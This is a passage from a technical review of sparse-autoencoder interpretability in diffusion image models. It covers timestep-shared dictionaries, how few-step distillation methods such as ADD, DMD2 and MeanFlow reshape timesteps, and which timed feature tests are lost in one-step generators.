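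Both tests use the features to recover when an input changed, but an input can change the activations without visibly changing the picture. Even at the 90th percentile of effect size, the LPIPS difference in the edited region fell from 0.63 for the earliest prompt switch to 0.04 for the latest. ReSAE could therefore identify when some changes occurred even though they hardly affected the image, so the team leaves the causal role of its features an open question.

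Steering also doesn't clearly distinguish the designs. The team edited images toward the second prompt throughout the run, with matched amounts of distortion, and most differences between dictionaries were within the margin of uncertainty. Even an SAE trained only on the first timestep and reused at all the others gave a gain not clearly different from ReSAE's, so a dictionary can be good for steering without recording when its features act.

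### One dictionary across blocks and steps

Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended the idea of a shared dictionary from steps to blocks. They trained one SAE with 10,240 features on all 50 steps of SDXL and on four of its blocks, down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. Since activations differ in scale and distribution between blocks, the method first rescales them to $\tilde{x}$ and passes them through a small adapter $A_b$ for each block $b$. Leaving out constant offsets, the encoder $E$ then computes

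$$u = E\,A_b(\tilde{x}) + \phi_t(t) + \phi_{b,t}(b,t),$$

and keeps the 20 largest positive entries. The term $\phi_t$ raises or lowers each feature according to the timestep, and $\phi_{b,t}$ adds a small correction for the block. Another term in the training loss pulls the average code of each block toward that of mid.0.

A common dictionary let Lei and Yao compare where a concept's features were active at different timesteps. At the start, down.2.1 had most of the activation for most concepts. Its share generally fell during the run, while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 rose. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, they show down.2.1 features that are active early and then decline as features in up.0.1 take over. The features most associated with a concept also change within a block. In down.2.1, the average overlap between a concept's top five features at the current timestep and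 its top five at the first fell from 0.75 to 0.49 over the run.

This shift fits the order found by editing, since down.2.1 governs composition and up.0.1 mostly governs colour and texture. It is plausible, but two parts of the method limit the evidence for it. A block's share can rise just because activation elsewhere has fallen, although the individual up.0.1 features did become stronger. Also, $\phi_t$ adds a learned amount to each feature at each timestep, so a feature's rise or fall partly reflects that term. Plotting $\phi_t$ for the same features would show how much.

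A shared feature doesn't have a shared effect either. In their mathematical appendix, Lei and Yao show that adding a little of a feature's vector $D_j$ to block $b$ at timestep $t$ changes the predicted noise by approximately

$$\Delta\hat{\epsilon} \approx \Delta z_j\,\sigma_b\,J_{b,t}\,D_j,$$

where $\Delta z_j$ is the amount added, $\sigma_b$ the scale of the block's activations and $J_{b,t}$ the sensitivity of the network's output to that block. This sensitivity depends on the timestep, the prompt and the image so far. The vector is the same throughout, but the network's response to it is not. SharedSAE's main demonstrations do not measure that response step by step, because they edit across the run. In one of them, suppressing features for nudity reduced the number of images flagged by a detector from 59 to 1 out of 142. This is good evidence that the features matter, but it doesn't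 show when.

Lei and Yao also tested whether their method selects the same features when conditions such as the prompt or seed change. For each of eight concepts, they selected the ten most relevant features under two different conditions and measured the overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. They also ran the prompt and seed tests on the SAEs trained on one-step SDXL Turbo.

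| What differs between the two selections | SharedSAE, 50 steps | One-step SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.811 | 0.803 |
| Random seeds | 0.525 | 0.737 |
| Range of timesteps | 0.735 | Impossible with one step |

An overlap of 0.81 means that about nine of the ten features are the same, and 0.53 means about seven. The two methods are equally stable across prompts, but a new seed changes SharedSAE's selection considerably more. Lei and Yao suggest that this is because random differences accumulate over 50 steps. They may be right, but the two cases also differ in the image model and in the SAE's design and training data. Measuring the overlap at SDXL's first step alone would test the explanation better.

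SharedSAE's selection changes less when the range of timesteps shifts than when the seed changes. As with TIDE, giving the SAE the timestep made little difference. Retraining without the timestep terms lowered the overlap between ranges only from 0.735 to 0.720.

### How much information is in the repetition?

The good linear predictions and the small benefit of timestep inputs both suggest that much of the activity at one step repeats that of earlier steps. In ReSAE's data, six recorded timesteps represent all 50 fairly well. Replacing each activation with the most recent recorded one, rescaled to fit, gave a relative squared error of 14%. Recording every fifth step reduced the error to 5%, while recording every twenty-fifth raised it to 41%. The activations of the first 10 to 15 steps resembled one another, and those of the remaining steps differed from each other mainly in scale.

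An ordinary image model has no memory of its previous activations, so calling this information "carried forward" is only a convenient shorthand. If a feature for a dog is active at steps 20 and 21, the network has computed it twice, from two nearly identical images.

A video model shows the same repetition. In *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) adapted Wan 2.1, a text-to-video transformer, to generate one frame at a time, with 50 denoising steps per frame. Halfway through its 30 layers, a frame's activations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 across the steps. High similarity can be misleading if all activations share a large common component, so their next experiment is stronger evidence. They ran all the layers for the first five steps and skipped 15 middle layers in the rest. After brief retraining, the model still produced videos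 with the same objects, layout and motion, so the original model had apparently been repeating work unnecessarily in those layers.

The last two layers differed much more from step to step, so the redundancy depends on layer depth. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in a four-step distilled video model. They attribute it to the earlier frames, which largely determine the content of the next one. A still image has no earlier frames, so its early steps may add more new content. ReSAE's results come from a single block, so neither study shows how redundant the late layers of an image model are.

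Because of this redundancy, 50 steps provide far fewer than 50 independent observations for validation. If a feature labelled "dog" is active on the dog at step 20, finding it active there at steps 21 to 50 adds little support for the label. The informative steps are those where activations change, and in the middle block of Stable Diffusion these are probably concentrated in the first part of the run and at the boundary after it. A model with fewer steps could therefore lose most of the trajectory but a smaller share of the evidence from activations.

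The same reasoning doesn't extend to interventions, because an edit can have different effects at two steps with almost the same activations. Tinaz and colleagues found that style edits worked better in the middle stage than in the final stage. If their model behaves like the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, both stages fall in the long stretch where activations differ mainly in scale. The middle stage may have worked better partly because an earlier edit leaves the network more denoising steps in which to act on it.

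## How are one-to-four-step generators made, and what becomes of their timesteps?

A many-step model can't become a few-step generator just by taking longer steps, because its sampler follows a curved path from noise to image in short straight moves, and a long move would miss the path. Step distillation trains a second network, the student, to cover the distance in one to four passes, with the many-step model as its teacher. The student normally starts as a copy of a trained diffusion model, which is the main reason to expect familiar features in it. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023), a student that started from random weights failed, with an FID of 294, compared with 21 for a student that started from trained weights. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones as a group, and lower is better.

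The methods differ in what they take from the teacher. The survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists single moves along the teacher's path, the endpoints of whole paths, and scores, which indicate how to make a noised image more probable. Progressive distillation, an early method, uses single moves. It trains one student step to replace two teacher steps, then makes the student the new teacher and repeats. The student has fewer timesteps, but they still correspond to points on the teacher's path. Most methods behind current one-step generators do not preserve this correspondence.

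### Consistency distillation

With a deterministic sampler, every partly denoised image leads to exactly one finished image. Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*, train a network $f$ to jump to that image from anywhere on the path:

$$f(x_t,t) = f(x_{t'},t') \quad \text{for all } t,t' \in [\epsilon,T].$$

Here $T$ is the highest noise level and $\epsilon$ is the tiny noise level at which the path ends. At $\epsilon$ the network must return its input unchanged, and the design guarantees this by mixing the input into the output with a weight that reaches one at $\epsilon$. Without this condition, a network that produced the same grey square for every input would satisfy the equation.

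Each training example starts with a real image, noised to a level $t_{n+1}$. The teacher takes one small step down to $t_n$, the student makes a finished image from each of the two points, and the loss penalises the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(t_n)\,d\big(f_\theta(x_{t_{n+1}},t_{n+1}),\,f_{\theta^-}(\hat{x}_{t_n},t_n)\big)\big].$$

The distance $d$ can be LPIPS, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $\theta^-$ is a running average of the student's earlier weights. Training draws $n$ uniformly from the whole range, so the student learns to finish an image from any noise level. *Simplifying, Stabilizing and Scaling Continuous-Time Consistency Models* (2024) covers the limit as the gap between the two levels shrinks to zero.

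The student can generate an image from pure noise in one pass. To use more passes, the sampler adds fresh noise to the result, at a lower level than the starting noise, and runs the network again. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, a second pass improved the FID from 6.20 to 4.70. The fresh noise also moves the run to a different path, which leads to a slightly different image. A four-step consistency run is therefore a series of four complete images, each after the first made from a noised copy of the one before, rather than a coarse version of the teacher's trajectory.

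Consistency trajectory models, a variant described by Mao and colleagues, take a second time as input and predict the image at that time instead of the finished one. Latent consistency models apply the original consistency method to compressed images, which made it practical for Stable Diffusion.

### Adversarial distillation

SDXL Turbo, the model in which Surkov and colleagues studied SAE features, comes from the method of Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, called ADD. Its training adds noise to a real image at one of just four timesteps, the highest of which is 1,000, or pure noise. From this input the student produces a clean image $\hat{x}_\theta$ in one pass, and the loss has two parts:

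$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\hat{x}_\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(\hat{x}_\theta).$$

The adversarial part uses a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the student's images from real ones while the student learns to make images it can't distinguish. The distillation part adds noise back to the student's image, has the teacher denoise it in a single step, and penalises the squared distance between the student's image and the teacher's. The teacher never runs a trajectory, so the student has no intermediate images to match.

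The paper calls both parts essential, but its ablation shows that the adversarial part contributes most. Alone it reached an FID of 20.8, compared with 20.6 for the two together and 316 for distillation alone. The teacher's contribution is clearer in how well the images match the prompt, though that gain was also small. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) points out that an adversarial objective alone does not make a student follow the teacher's flow from noise to image. SDXL Turbo keeps roughly the same layout when it makes an image from the same starting noise in one, two or four steps, but this agreement between the student's own runs is little evidence that it follows the teacher's path.

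*Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Boesel and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to compressed images. This version, LADD, turned Stable Diffusion 3 into SD3-Turbo, which matched its teacher's image quality in four steps instead of 50 but followed prompts slightly less well. During training, noise is added to the student's image, and the discriminator judges the result using the teacher's internal features. When the noise was mostly low, textures looked realistic but scenes lacked coherence. Very high noise improved coherence but reduced fine detail. The noise level used in the training loss therefore still affects layout at the high end and texture at the low end, even when the student makes an image in one pass.

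SD3-Turbo was trained at noise levels of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, where 1 is pure noise. For high resolutions, the team used only the two lowest levels for the first 500 iterations. They then devoted 70% of training to pure noise, the level of the first generation step, and 10% to each of the others.

FLUX.1[schnell] probably belongs to the same family. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (October 2026), a study of the safety of few-step models, it is publicly described as trained with LADD, but its teacher and full recipe remain undisclosed, so outsiders can't assume that it was trained at the four levels used for SD3-Turbo. The study also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which it describes as an ADD model, and a version of FLUX made with SCFM, a lighter method that aims for three to eight steps and stays closer to the velocities that the teacher predicts.

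### Distribution matching

A student can also learn to produce the same range of images as its teacher without matching any particular noise to any particular image. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, do this with two diffusion models. One is the frozen teacher, and the other trains continually on the student's current output. Each provides a score for a noised student image $x_t$, which is the direction in which the image becomes more probable according to that model. The student's weights change according to the difference:

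$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z,t}\left[\big(s_{\mathrm{real}}(x_t,t)-s_{\mathrm{fake}}(x_t,t)\big)\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

Here $G_\theta(z)$ is the image the student makes from noise $z$, and $x_t$ is that image with noise added. If the student generates too many close-up portraits, the second model assigns them a higher probability than the teacher does, and this difference trains the student to generate fewer. The correction disappears once the two models assign the same probabilities.

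An earlier version of the method also trained the student to reproduce the teacher's image for each starting noise. Yin and colleagues dropped this requirement because it tied the student to the teacher's paths and limited its quality. They updated the second model five times per student update to keep training stable, and added an adversarial loss with real images. A student distilled from SDXL with the resulting method, DMD2, reached an FID of 19.3 in four passes, about the same as SDXL in 100.

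DMD2's four-step student works at timesteps 999, 749, 499 and 249, and the sampler adds fresh noise between them. Earlier methods, including ADD, trained the later steps on noised photographs, but during sampling those steps receive noised images from the student itself. DMD2 removes this mismatch by training those steps on intermediate images that the student generates. Without this change, the FID for small patches, which reflects fine detail, worsened from 20.9 to 24.2. The change also matters for studying the student's features, because a photograph noised to timestep 499 differs from the inputs the student was trained on at that timestep.

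In the one-step version for SDXL, the timestep no longer indicates how much noise the input contains. The student starts from pure noise, but the network receives timestep 399, which Yin and colleagues chose because the images otherwise contained blocky artefacts. In the teacher, 399 means a partly denoised image, so matching the two models by timestep would give a different comparison from matching them by amount of noise. Since the student's timestep never changes, the scaling and shifting that the network derives from it are also constant and give its features no information about time.

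### Rectified flow and reflow

Rectified flow is instead meant to make the path straight enough for one long step. Flow models train on straight lines between noise and images, but *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (Geng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains why the paths they learn still curve. Many lines pass through the same point in different directions, and the network can only learn their average there. This average changes as the image moves, so its path bends.

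Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *InstaFlow*, reduce the bending with a procedure called reflow. Ordinary training pairs each image with random noise. Reflow instead pairs each starting noise $X_0$ with the image $X_1$ that the current model makes from it, and trains a new model on straight lines between them:

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\int_0^1 \big\|(X_1-X_0)-v(X_t,t)\big\|^2\,dt, \qquad X_t=(1-t)X_0+tX_1.$$

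In this notation time runs the other way, with noise at $t=0$ and the image at $t=1$. (Both training objectives also use the prompt, omitted here.) The new lines disagree less often about direction, so the learned paths are straighter. After reflow, the team distils the model by training a single step from pure noise to land on the image that the reflowed model would make:

$$\min_{\tilde v}\ \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(X_1,\ X_0+\tilde v(X_0)\big)\big].$$

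The first objective covers every noise level, while the second covers only pure noise. Their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 show why both were necessary:

| Model | Steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Distilled directly, without reflow | 1 | 40.9 |
| After one round of reflow | 25 | 22.1 |
| After one round of reflow | 1 | 68.3 |
| After reflow and distillation | 1 | 31.0 |

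If the paths were exactly straight, the reflowed model would do as well in one step as in 25. The fall in quality shows that the paths were far from straight enough, so one-step generation still needed distillation. Longer training later lowered the one-step FID to 23.3.

### Average velocity

The velocity in an ordinary flow model is the direction of travel at one moment. Geng and colleagues instead train a network, MeanFlow, to predict the average velocity between two times, which is all a sampler needs to jump from one to the other. With noise at $t=1$ and the image at $t=0$ again, the average between $r$ and $t$ is

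$$u(z_t,r,t) = \frac{1}{t-r}\int_r^t v(z_\tau,\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Computing this integral for every training example would mean running the model each time. To avoid it, the method multiplies both sides by $t-r$ and differentiates with respect to $t$, which gives

$$u(z_t,r,t) = v(z_t,t)-(t-r)\frac{d}{dt}u(z_t,r,t).$$

The right-hand side contains only the velocity at one moment and the rate at which the network's own prediction changes along the path. Training uses the difference between a noise sample and an image as the velocity and calculates the rate from the network, so it needs neither a teacher nor a simulated path. The original MeanFlow is therefore, strictly speaking, a few-step generator made without distillation. It reached an FID of 3.43 in one step on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

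Sampling is a jump of the right length in the predicted direction,

$$z_r = z_t-(t-r)\,u(z_t,r,t),$$

with no fresh noise. If the network is accurate, every intermediate image lies on the same path, whatever the number of steps. And when $r$ approaches $t$, the average velocity becomes the ordinary one, so the same weights also contain a many-step model. This makes MeanFlow attractive for studying timing, because a researcher could compare one, four and fifty steps without changing the network. Consistency models correspond to the special case in which $r$ is always zero.

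Several successors followed within about a year, including SplitMeanFlow, AlphaFlow, Decoupled MeanFlow and SoFlow (cited in *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion*, 2026). Others extended the approach from image categories to written prompts. *Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text* (2026) reports scores of 0.74 with one step and 0.85 with two on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for. With four steps, its model rivalled a 30-step baseline. *Stabilizing, Scaling & Enhancing MeanFlow for Large-scale Diffusion Distillation* (2026) uses MeanFlow to distil large text-to-image models and reports up to 12 times fewer steps than the teachers. It had to address unstable training and a "mean-seeking bias" when the steps are few, so applying MeanFlow to large models still takes extra work.

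### Which noise levels are left?

The table compares the methods in the forms described above. Every noisy image lies on one of the teacher's paths, so the fifth column shows whether a run stays on the path it started on.

| Method | Noise levels in training | Noise levels when sampling | Fresh noise between steps | Stays on the teacher's path | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency distillation | Full range | Pure noise, then any lower levels | Yes | No | Absent from the original; an input in latent consistency models |
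| ADD (SDXL Turbo) | Four timesteps, the highest 1,000 | 1,000, then lower ones | Depends on the sampler | Training does not require it | None when sampling |
| LADD (SD3-Turbo) | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | One step: 1; two steps: 1 and 0.5; four steps: all | Yes | No | Only in the teacher's images used for training |
| DMD2, four-step SDXL | 999, 749, 499, 249 | The same four | Yes | No | Fixed strength, learned from the teacher |
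| DMD2, one-step SDXL | Pure noise, labelled 399 | The same | No second step | No intermediate image | Fixed strength, learned from the teacher |
| InstaFlow | Full range in reflow, then pure noise only | Pure noise | No second step | No intermediate image | In the images used for training |
| MeanFlow | Full range, as pairs of times | Pure noise, then any lower levels | No | Approximately, on the path of its own flow | Fixed strength, in the training target |

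Two one-step generators can thus differ greatly in which noise levels they were trained to handle. A consistency model learns to handle every level, even if users only sample it in one step, so researchers can test its features on photographs noised to any level, as Kim and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion. SD3-Turbo supports this at only four levels, and InstaFlow's final training covered only pure noise. Both started from networks trained on the full range, so they may retain some ability at other levels. But distillation did nothing to preserve that ability, so odd activations at those levels could be a side effect of the training rather than a property of the feature.

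The student and teacher have different tasks even at the same noise level. Given pure noise, the teacher can predict a blurry image that later steps refine, whereas the student has to produce the layout, objects and textures in one pass. At lower noise, the student's input already determines the layout, so less remains to be generated. A consistency model may therefore still shift from layout to texture as noise decreases, although its high-noise passes must produce texture too.

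Most of these models run only one pass per step because of how they handle guidance. This simplifies feature editing but rules out editing two passes with opposite signs, which worked best in SDXL.

Fresh noise added between steps makes the timing of a feature's effects harder to interpret. In SD3-Turbo, the input to the second of four steps is one-quarter the first step's image and three-quarters new noise, which hides fine texture much more than layout. An edit to texture in the first step may therefore disappear because noise covered it, regardless of what the feature normally does. The new noise also changes the picture, so a fair comparison requires the edited and unedited runs to share the same noise at each step.

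### Straight paths still have timing

It is tempting to think that timing matters only because the teacher's path curves, and that it would disappear if the path were straight. A short calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows that this is wrong. Suppose an image is a single number, and a model turns the starting noise $z$ into the finished image $G(z)$ along a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)z+tG(z).$$

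Time runs from noise at $t=0$ to the image at $t=1$. Let $g=G'(z)$ be the slope of $G$, and assume it is always positive so that paths never cross. A small push $\delta$ at time $t$ moves the number to a neighbouring path, which began at $z+\Delta z$. The distance between the two paths at time $t$ is $((1-t)+tg)\,\Delta z$, and this has to equal $\delta$. At the end they are $g\,\Delta z$ apart, so each unit of push moves the finished image by

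$$\frac{g}{(1-t)+tg}.$$

| Slope | Push at $t=0$ | Push at $t=0.5$ | Push at $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g=5$ | 5 | 1.67 | 1 |
| $g=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $g=0.2$ | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1 |

With a slope of 5, neighbouring paths spread apart, and an early push has five times the effect of one at the end. With a slope of 0.2, they converge, so later pushes matter more. The time of the push makes no difference only when neighbouring paths are parallel. A real image has many dimensions, and some changes to the noise may grow while others shrink. Different properties of a picture could therefore be most sensitive to pushes at different times, even if every path were straight.

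An edit to a feature pushes the image indirectly, by changing the velocity that the network predicts. Suppose it adds $\delta$ to the velocity at just one of $N$ equal steps. By the end of that step the image has moved by $\delta/N$, and the remaining steps stretch the shift. For a slope of 5 and 20 steps, they multiply it by 4.2 after an edit at the first step, by 1.67 after the tenth and by 1 after the last. With four steps the factors are 2.5, 1.67, 1.25 and 1, so the timing is still there, but the contrast between early and late edits is smaller. (This assumes that the same edit changes the velocity equally at every step, which is unlikely in a real network, and that the sampler adds no fresh noise.)

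With a single step, the edit moves the finished image by $\delta$, and no later pass can amplify or reduce the change. The slope of $G$ may be the same as before, and a researcher could still measure it by perturbing the starting noise. The researcher can also edit a feature inside the one pass, but has no second step to compare the result with.

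## Which tests of a feature need more than one step?

Timed interventions produce evidence by comparison. Their results fit in a table with a row for each outcome, such as whether an object moved, and a column for each set of steps that the researcher edited. Most experiments edit an unbroken window, such as steps 11 to 20. A run of $N$ steps has $N$ windows of one step, $N-1$ windows of two steps, and so on up to the single window that covers the whole run:

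$$N+(N-1)+\cdots+1=\frac{N(N+1)}{2}.$$

That makes 1,275 possible columns for 50 steps, 10 for four steps and 1 for one step.

Researchers test only a few of the possible windows. Tinaz and colleagues used three. In 25-step runs of SDXL, Surkov and colleagues used nine of the 325: five windows of five steps each, and four longer ones that lasted to the end. Their example pictures suggest that features from up.0.1 start to have an effect later than features from down.2.1.

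Many of the columns also overlap. Lei and Yao derive an approximation for how a small edit changes the final image $y_N$:

$$\Delta y_N \approx \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Phi_{N,k+1}\,U_k.$$

$U_k$ is the change that the edit makes to the image at step $k$ (counting from zero), and $\Phi_{N,k+1}$ describes how all the later steps stretch, shrink or redirect that change. In this approximation, the effect of a window is the sum of the effects of its steps, so 50 single-step edits would determine the results for all 1,275 windows. Longer windows add information only when the edits are strong enough to interact. Going from 50 steps to four therefore loses proportionally less information than the fall from 1,275 windows to 10. Going from four steps to one is more serious, because effects at different steps can no longer be compared.

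### Four tests that disappear

The simplest test that a one-step generator rules out is repeating an edit at another step, with the vector, strength, position and starting noise unchanged. Without this test, a researcher who edits a feature and sees the layout change can't tell whether the effect depends on when the edit was made. A one-step experiment can still use other controls, such as a random vector of the same size, but these test whether the direction of the edit matters rather than its timing.

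The second test that needs more than one step is the double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. If one brain injury impairs speech but not memory, and another impairs memory but not speech, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. The equivalent for features is an edit at an early step that changes layout but not style, and an edit at a middle step that does the reverse.

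Using one step also rules out tests that try to recover when a change entered the run, such as the ReSAE test that switched prompts. A 50-step run has 49 points between steps where a switch could happen, a four-step run has three and a one-step run has none. Researchers also can't check whether they would select the same features for a concept from a different range of steps. Lei and Yao's stability table has no entry for the one-step SAEs in the row for this check.

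| Test | Question | Fewest steps | With four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same edit at another time | Does the time of the edit matter? | 2 | Four single steps to compare |
| Double dissociation | Do two features matter at different times? | 2 | Possible between any two steps |
| Recovering a switch | When did a change enter the run? | 3 | Three possible answers |
| Shifted window | Does the selection of features depend on the steps used? | 2 | Possible with windows of one to three steps |

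All of these tests are possible in principle with four steps, but some steps may change the image much more than others. In *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models*, Asiimwe, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the output layer of FLUX.1[schnell] to activations from inside each step to see what finished image those activations implied. By the end of the first of four steps, the implied image was already close to the final one, so the other three steps may have little layout left to change.

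### Layout and style in one column

The success rates from Tinaz and colleagues show the practical effect of a missing dissociation. The last column represents a one-step generator, which would have one success rate for each kind of edit, $p$ and $q$.

| Edit | Early | Middle | Final | Only step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears in the chosen quadrant | 80% | 35% | 23% | $p$ |
| Image becomes more similar to the target style | 69% | 93% | 78% | $q$ |

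From the early to the middle stage, the success rate in the first row falls and the rate in the second rises. These opposite changes are more informative than any single rate because greater sensitivity at one stage can't explain them. Early edits did change the picture most overall, but if that were the only difference between the stages, both kinds of edit should work best early. The dissociation is still imperfect, given the doubts about the early style features.

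If $p$ is 80% and $q$ is 90%, both edits work, but we could not use these two numbers to tell a layout feature from a style feature. The gap between them means little, because a random edit would score about 25% on the first test and about 50% on the second. We also can't calculate $p$ and $q$ from the other columns, which are for a different model and a different kind of edit.

The two features may still differ in what they do to the picture. If one moves a dog and the other turns a photograph into a cartoon, the labels "layout" and "style" reasonably describe their effects. But some features have mixed effects. For example, a beach feature might both lower the horizon and add the colour of sand. In a generator with many steps, editing only the middle steps could show whether the feature can add the colour after the composition is set. In a one-step generator, both changes happen together,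 so the researcher can't separate them by time.

### An edit to the whole run

An edit in a one-step generator is most comparable to the same edit made at every step of a many-step run. Comparing it with an edit at only the first step is misleading, because an edit at the first of 50 steps leaves the other 49 untouched, whereas an edit in a one-step generator affects its only pass. For activations, the first step may be the right comparison, because the network's input is pure noise in both cases. This shared input makes it easy to mistake the single column in a one-step table for the early column of a longer one, even when the table reports edits.

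MeanFlow makes this clearer, because its output in one step is the average velocity over the whole path. An edit that shifts this average by $\delta$ has the same effect on it as adding $\delta$ to the velocity throughout the run. It also has the same effect as adding $2\delta$ during the noisy half only, or $2\delta$ during the cleaner half only. The result therefore can't be assigned to a time. (This ignores how each push alters the path that follows. Including it would change the sizes of the pushes, but different schedules could still lead to the same image.)

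So a style edit that fails at the teacher's early stage may well succeed in a one-step student. The two results don't contradict each other, because the student's edit also covers the work the teacher does in its middle stage.

The same applies less strongly to four-step models. *Generative World Renderer at the Speed of Play* (2026), which distils a 50-step renderer to four steps, points out that each of the four has to approximate a much longer stretch than the teacher learned to cover. Each replaces an average of 12.5 original steps. Four steps still allow some tests of when a feature acts, but researchers do not always run them. In *DifFRACT*, the default intervention on FLUX.1[schnell] rescales a feature at all four steps, so it gives only the kind of result that a one-step model could also give.

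Having only one step also limits practical editing. In Surkov and colleagues' examples, edits applied at every step changed the original picture a great deal, while edits that started later preserved more of it. A researcher with a one-step generator can't start an edit later, but can still make it gentler by weakening it or restricting it to part of the image.

### No later pass

For a one-step run, Lei and Yao's sum reduces to its first term, $U_0$. This effect is direct because it reaches the image without another pass, though the remaining layers of the same pass can still weaken or strengthen it. In a four-step run, three more passes follow an edit at the first step, and each may exaggerate the change, repair damage or restore something the edit removed.

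If a many-step model produces a clean picture after an edit, later steps may have removed a distortion that a one-step model would leave visible. Artefacts after a one-step edit are therefore weak evidence that the feature is a poor one. Removing a feature and seeing no change is more informative with one step. In a many-step model, an earlier step may already have drawn the object, as happened with the lighthouse in the first section. A one-step generator rules out that explanation, although another feature in the same pass could still compensate.

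Controls that act on the partly finished sample between steps have no equivalent in a one-step generator. *SPID* (2025) shows this in protein design, where quality depended on scaling down the fresh noise added between steps. Its one-step generator had no such noise to scale, and only 0.4% of its proteins were designable, meaning plausible targets for a real amino-acid sequence. Scaling the starting noise instead produced almost no designable proteins, either with the undistilled teacher or with two one-step students. More steps alone were not enough, since 20 steps without the scaling reached only 37%. Proteins are a distant comparison for images, but the result suggests that a control that works between steps may not work at the start of a run.

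### Comparing a student with its teacher

If a feature has a different effect in a one-step student than in its many-step teacher, the difference could come from the strength of the edit as well as the number of steps. In a flow model with equal steps, adding the same amount to the velocity for one step of four moves the image 12.5 times as far as adding it for one step of 50, before later steps amplify or shrink the change. Adding it at every step makes the total change equal, but the same feature vector may still affect the two networks' outputs by different amounts.

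A fairer comparison would test several strengths in each model and compare edits that change the picture by the same amount. RIEBench, an image-editing benchmark that Surkov and colleagues created to compare kinds of features, plots how well an edited image matches the desired change against how much it differs from the original. The same kind of plot could be used to compare a student with its teacher.

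Guidance is another confound, because SDXL uses it and SDXL Turbo does not. In FLUX.1[dev], the guidance strength is one of the inputs that set the scale and shift inside each block, so guidance can affect the activations even in a model that runs one pass per step. Distillation also changes the student's weights, so an SAE trained on one model may describe the other less accurately.

The renderer's training procedure suggests how to separate some of these causes. Its developers first trained a student to reproduce the guided prediction in one pass per step, keeping all 50 steps. They then cut the schedule to 32, 16, 8 and finally 4 steps, and finished with a refinement stage that included adversarial training. Testing the same feature on the model from each stage would show whether its effect changed when guidance was distilled into the model, when the number of steps fell or when the training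 objective changed. Few developers release such intermediate models, but SDXL Turbo allows a simpler check because the same weights can run in one step or four. Both runs use the same training and no guidance, though the later steps of the four-step run receive different inputs.

### What a single pass makes easier

Losing these tests is acceptable for some purposes. Surkov and colleagues found SDXL Turbo convenient to study because it is fairly compact, needs few steps and has a small number of clearly separated components. With only one pass, a researcher also doesn't have to work out which of 50 edits produced a change, or whether an edit had its effect by altering the image that later steps worked from.

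Circuit tracing is a more concrete example of the advantage. *DifFRACT* uses transcoders, sparse networks that predict the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input, to trace which earlier features contributed to a given one. Each graph covers a single denoising step, so in a four-step run it leaves out how a feature at step 1 affects the features at step 2 by changing the image. A one-step generator has no such effects between steps, but the graph would still be incomplete because the method does not model FLUX.1's 38 single-stream blocks.

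Sensitivity, specificity and causality can also be tested with one step. In RIEBench, two runs start from the same noise with prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny. The researchers take the features that are active on the pig and insert them into the bunny's run. If the bunny becomes more like a pig and little else changes, the features must have detected something about the pig and had a fairly specific effect on the image. SAE features did better than individual neurons or whole activations in eight of nine kinds of edit, all except deleting objects. The researchers used SDXL Turbo's four-step mode, but they averaged each feature's strength over the steps when choosing which ones to transfer. Their choice therefore didn't depend on timing, and the same test would work with one step.

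Tinaz and colleagues object that a single-step model cannot capture how features evolve during generation, which they consider essential for understanding and controlling diffusion. They are right that one step cannot show this evolution, and this limits what the one-step study can show about diffusion models in general. But it gives no reason to doubt that a feature in SDXL Turbo responds to sunglasses or that adding the feature produces them.

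They also expect similar concepts in other architectures, because they attribute the concepts mainly to the diffusion training objective. That argument doesn't directly apply to distilled models, which are trained with other objectives.

### Untestable and false

A claim such as "this feature sets the layout early" can mean several things when applied to a one-step generator. If it is about the many-step teacher, it has to be tested on the teacher, and distillation doesn't make it less true. If it is about the student's denoising steps, it has no clear meaning because there is no later step to compare with, so it would be wrong to call it either confirmed or refuted.

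It can also be a claim about the order of computation inside the student's single pass, with the first layers working out layout and later ones texture. Timed interventions across steps can't test that claim. Asiimwe and colleagues found a gradual progression from noise to image across the layers of several one-step generators, so a network that has lost its external steps doesn't necessarily compute everything at once. But features may not keep their old place in the order, so one that affects style halfway through the teacher's run may not sit halfway through the student's layers.

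## Do features carry over between a distilled model and its many-step original?

Features largely carry over, if that means that adding the same vector has a similar effect on the picture in both models. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on one-step SDXL Turbo, then used the same feature vectors, without retraining, in four-step Turbo and in SDXL itself. The vectors still changed images in recognisable ways. The evidence is stronger for four-step Turbo, where they scored the edited images, than for SDXL, where they provided only a reconstruction test and example pictures.

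These SAEs were trained on data from only one denoising step, so their features were learned without any information about time. A researcher can use one of these features to edit a 25-step model and test whether the effect depends on the step at which the edit is made.

### Reconstruction beyond the first step

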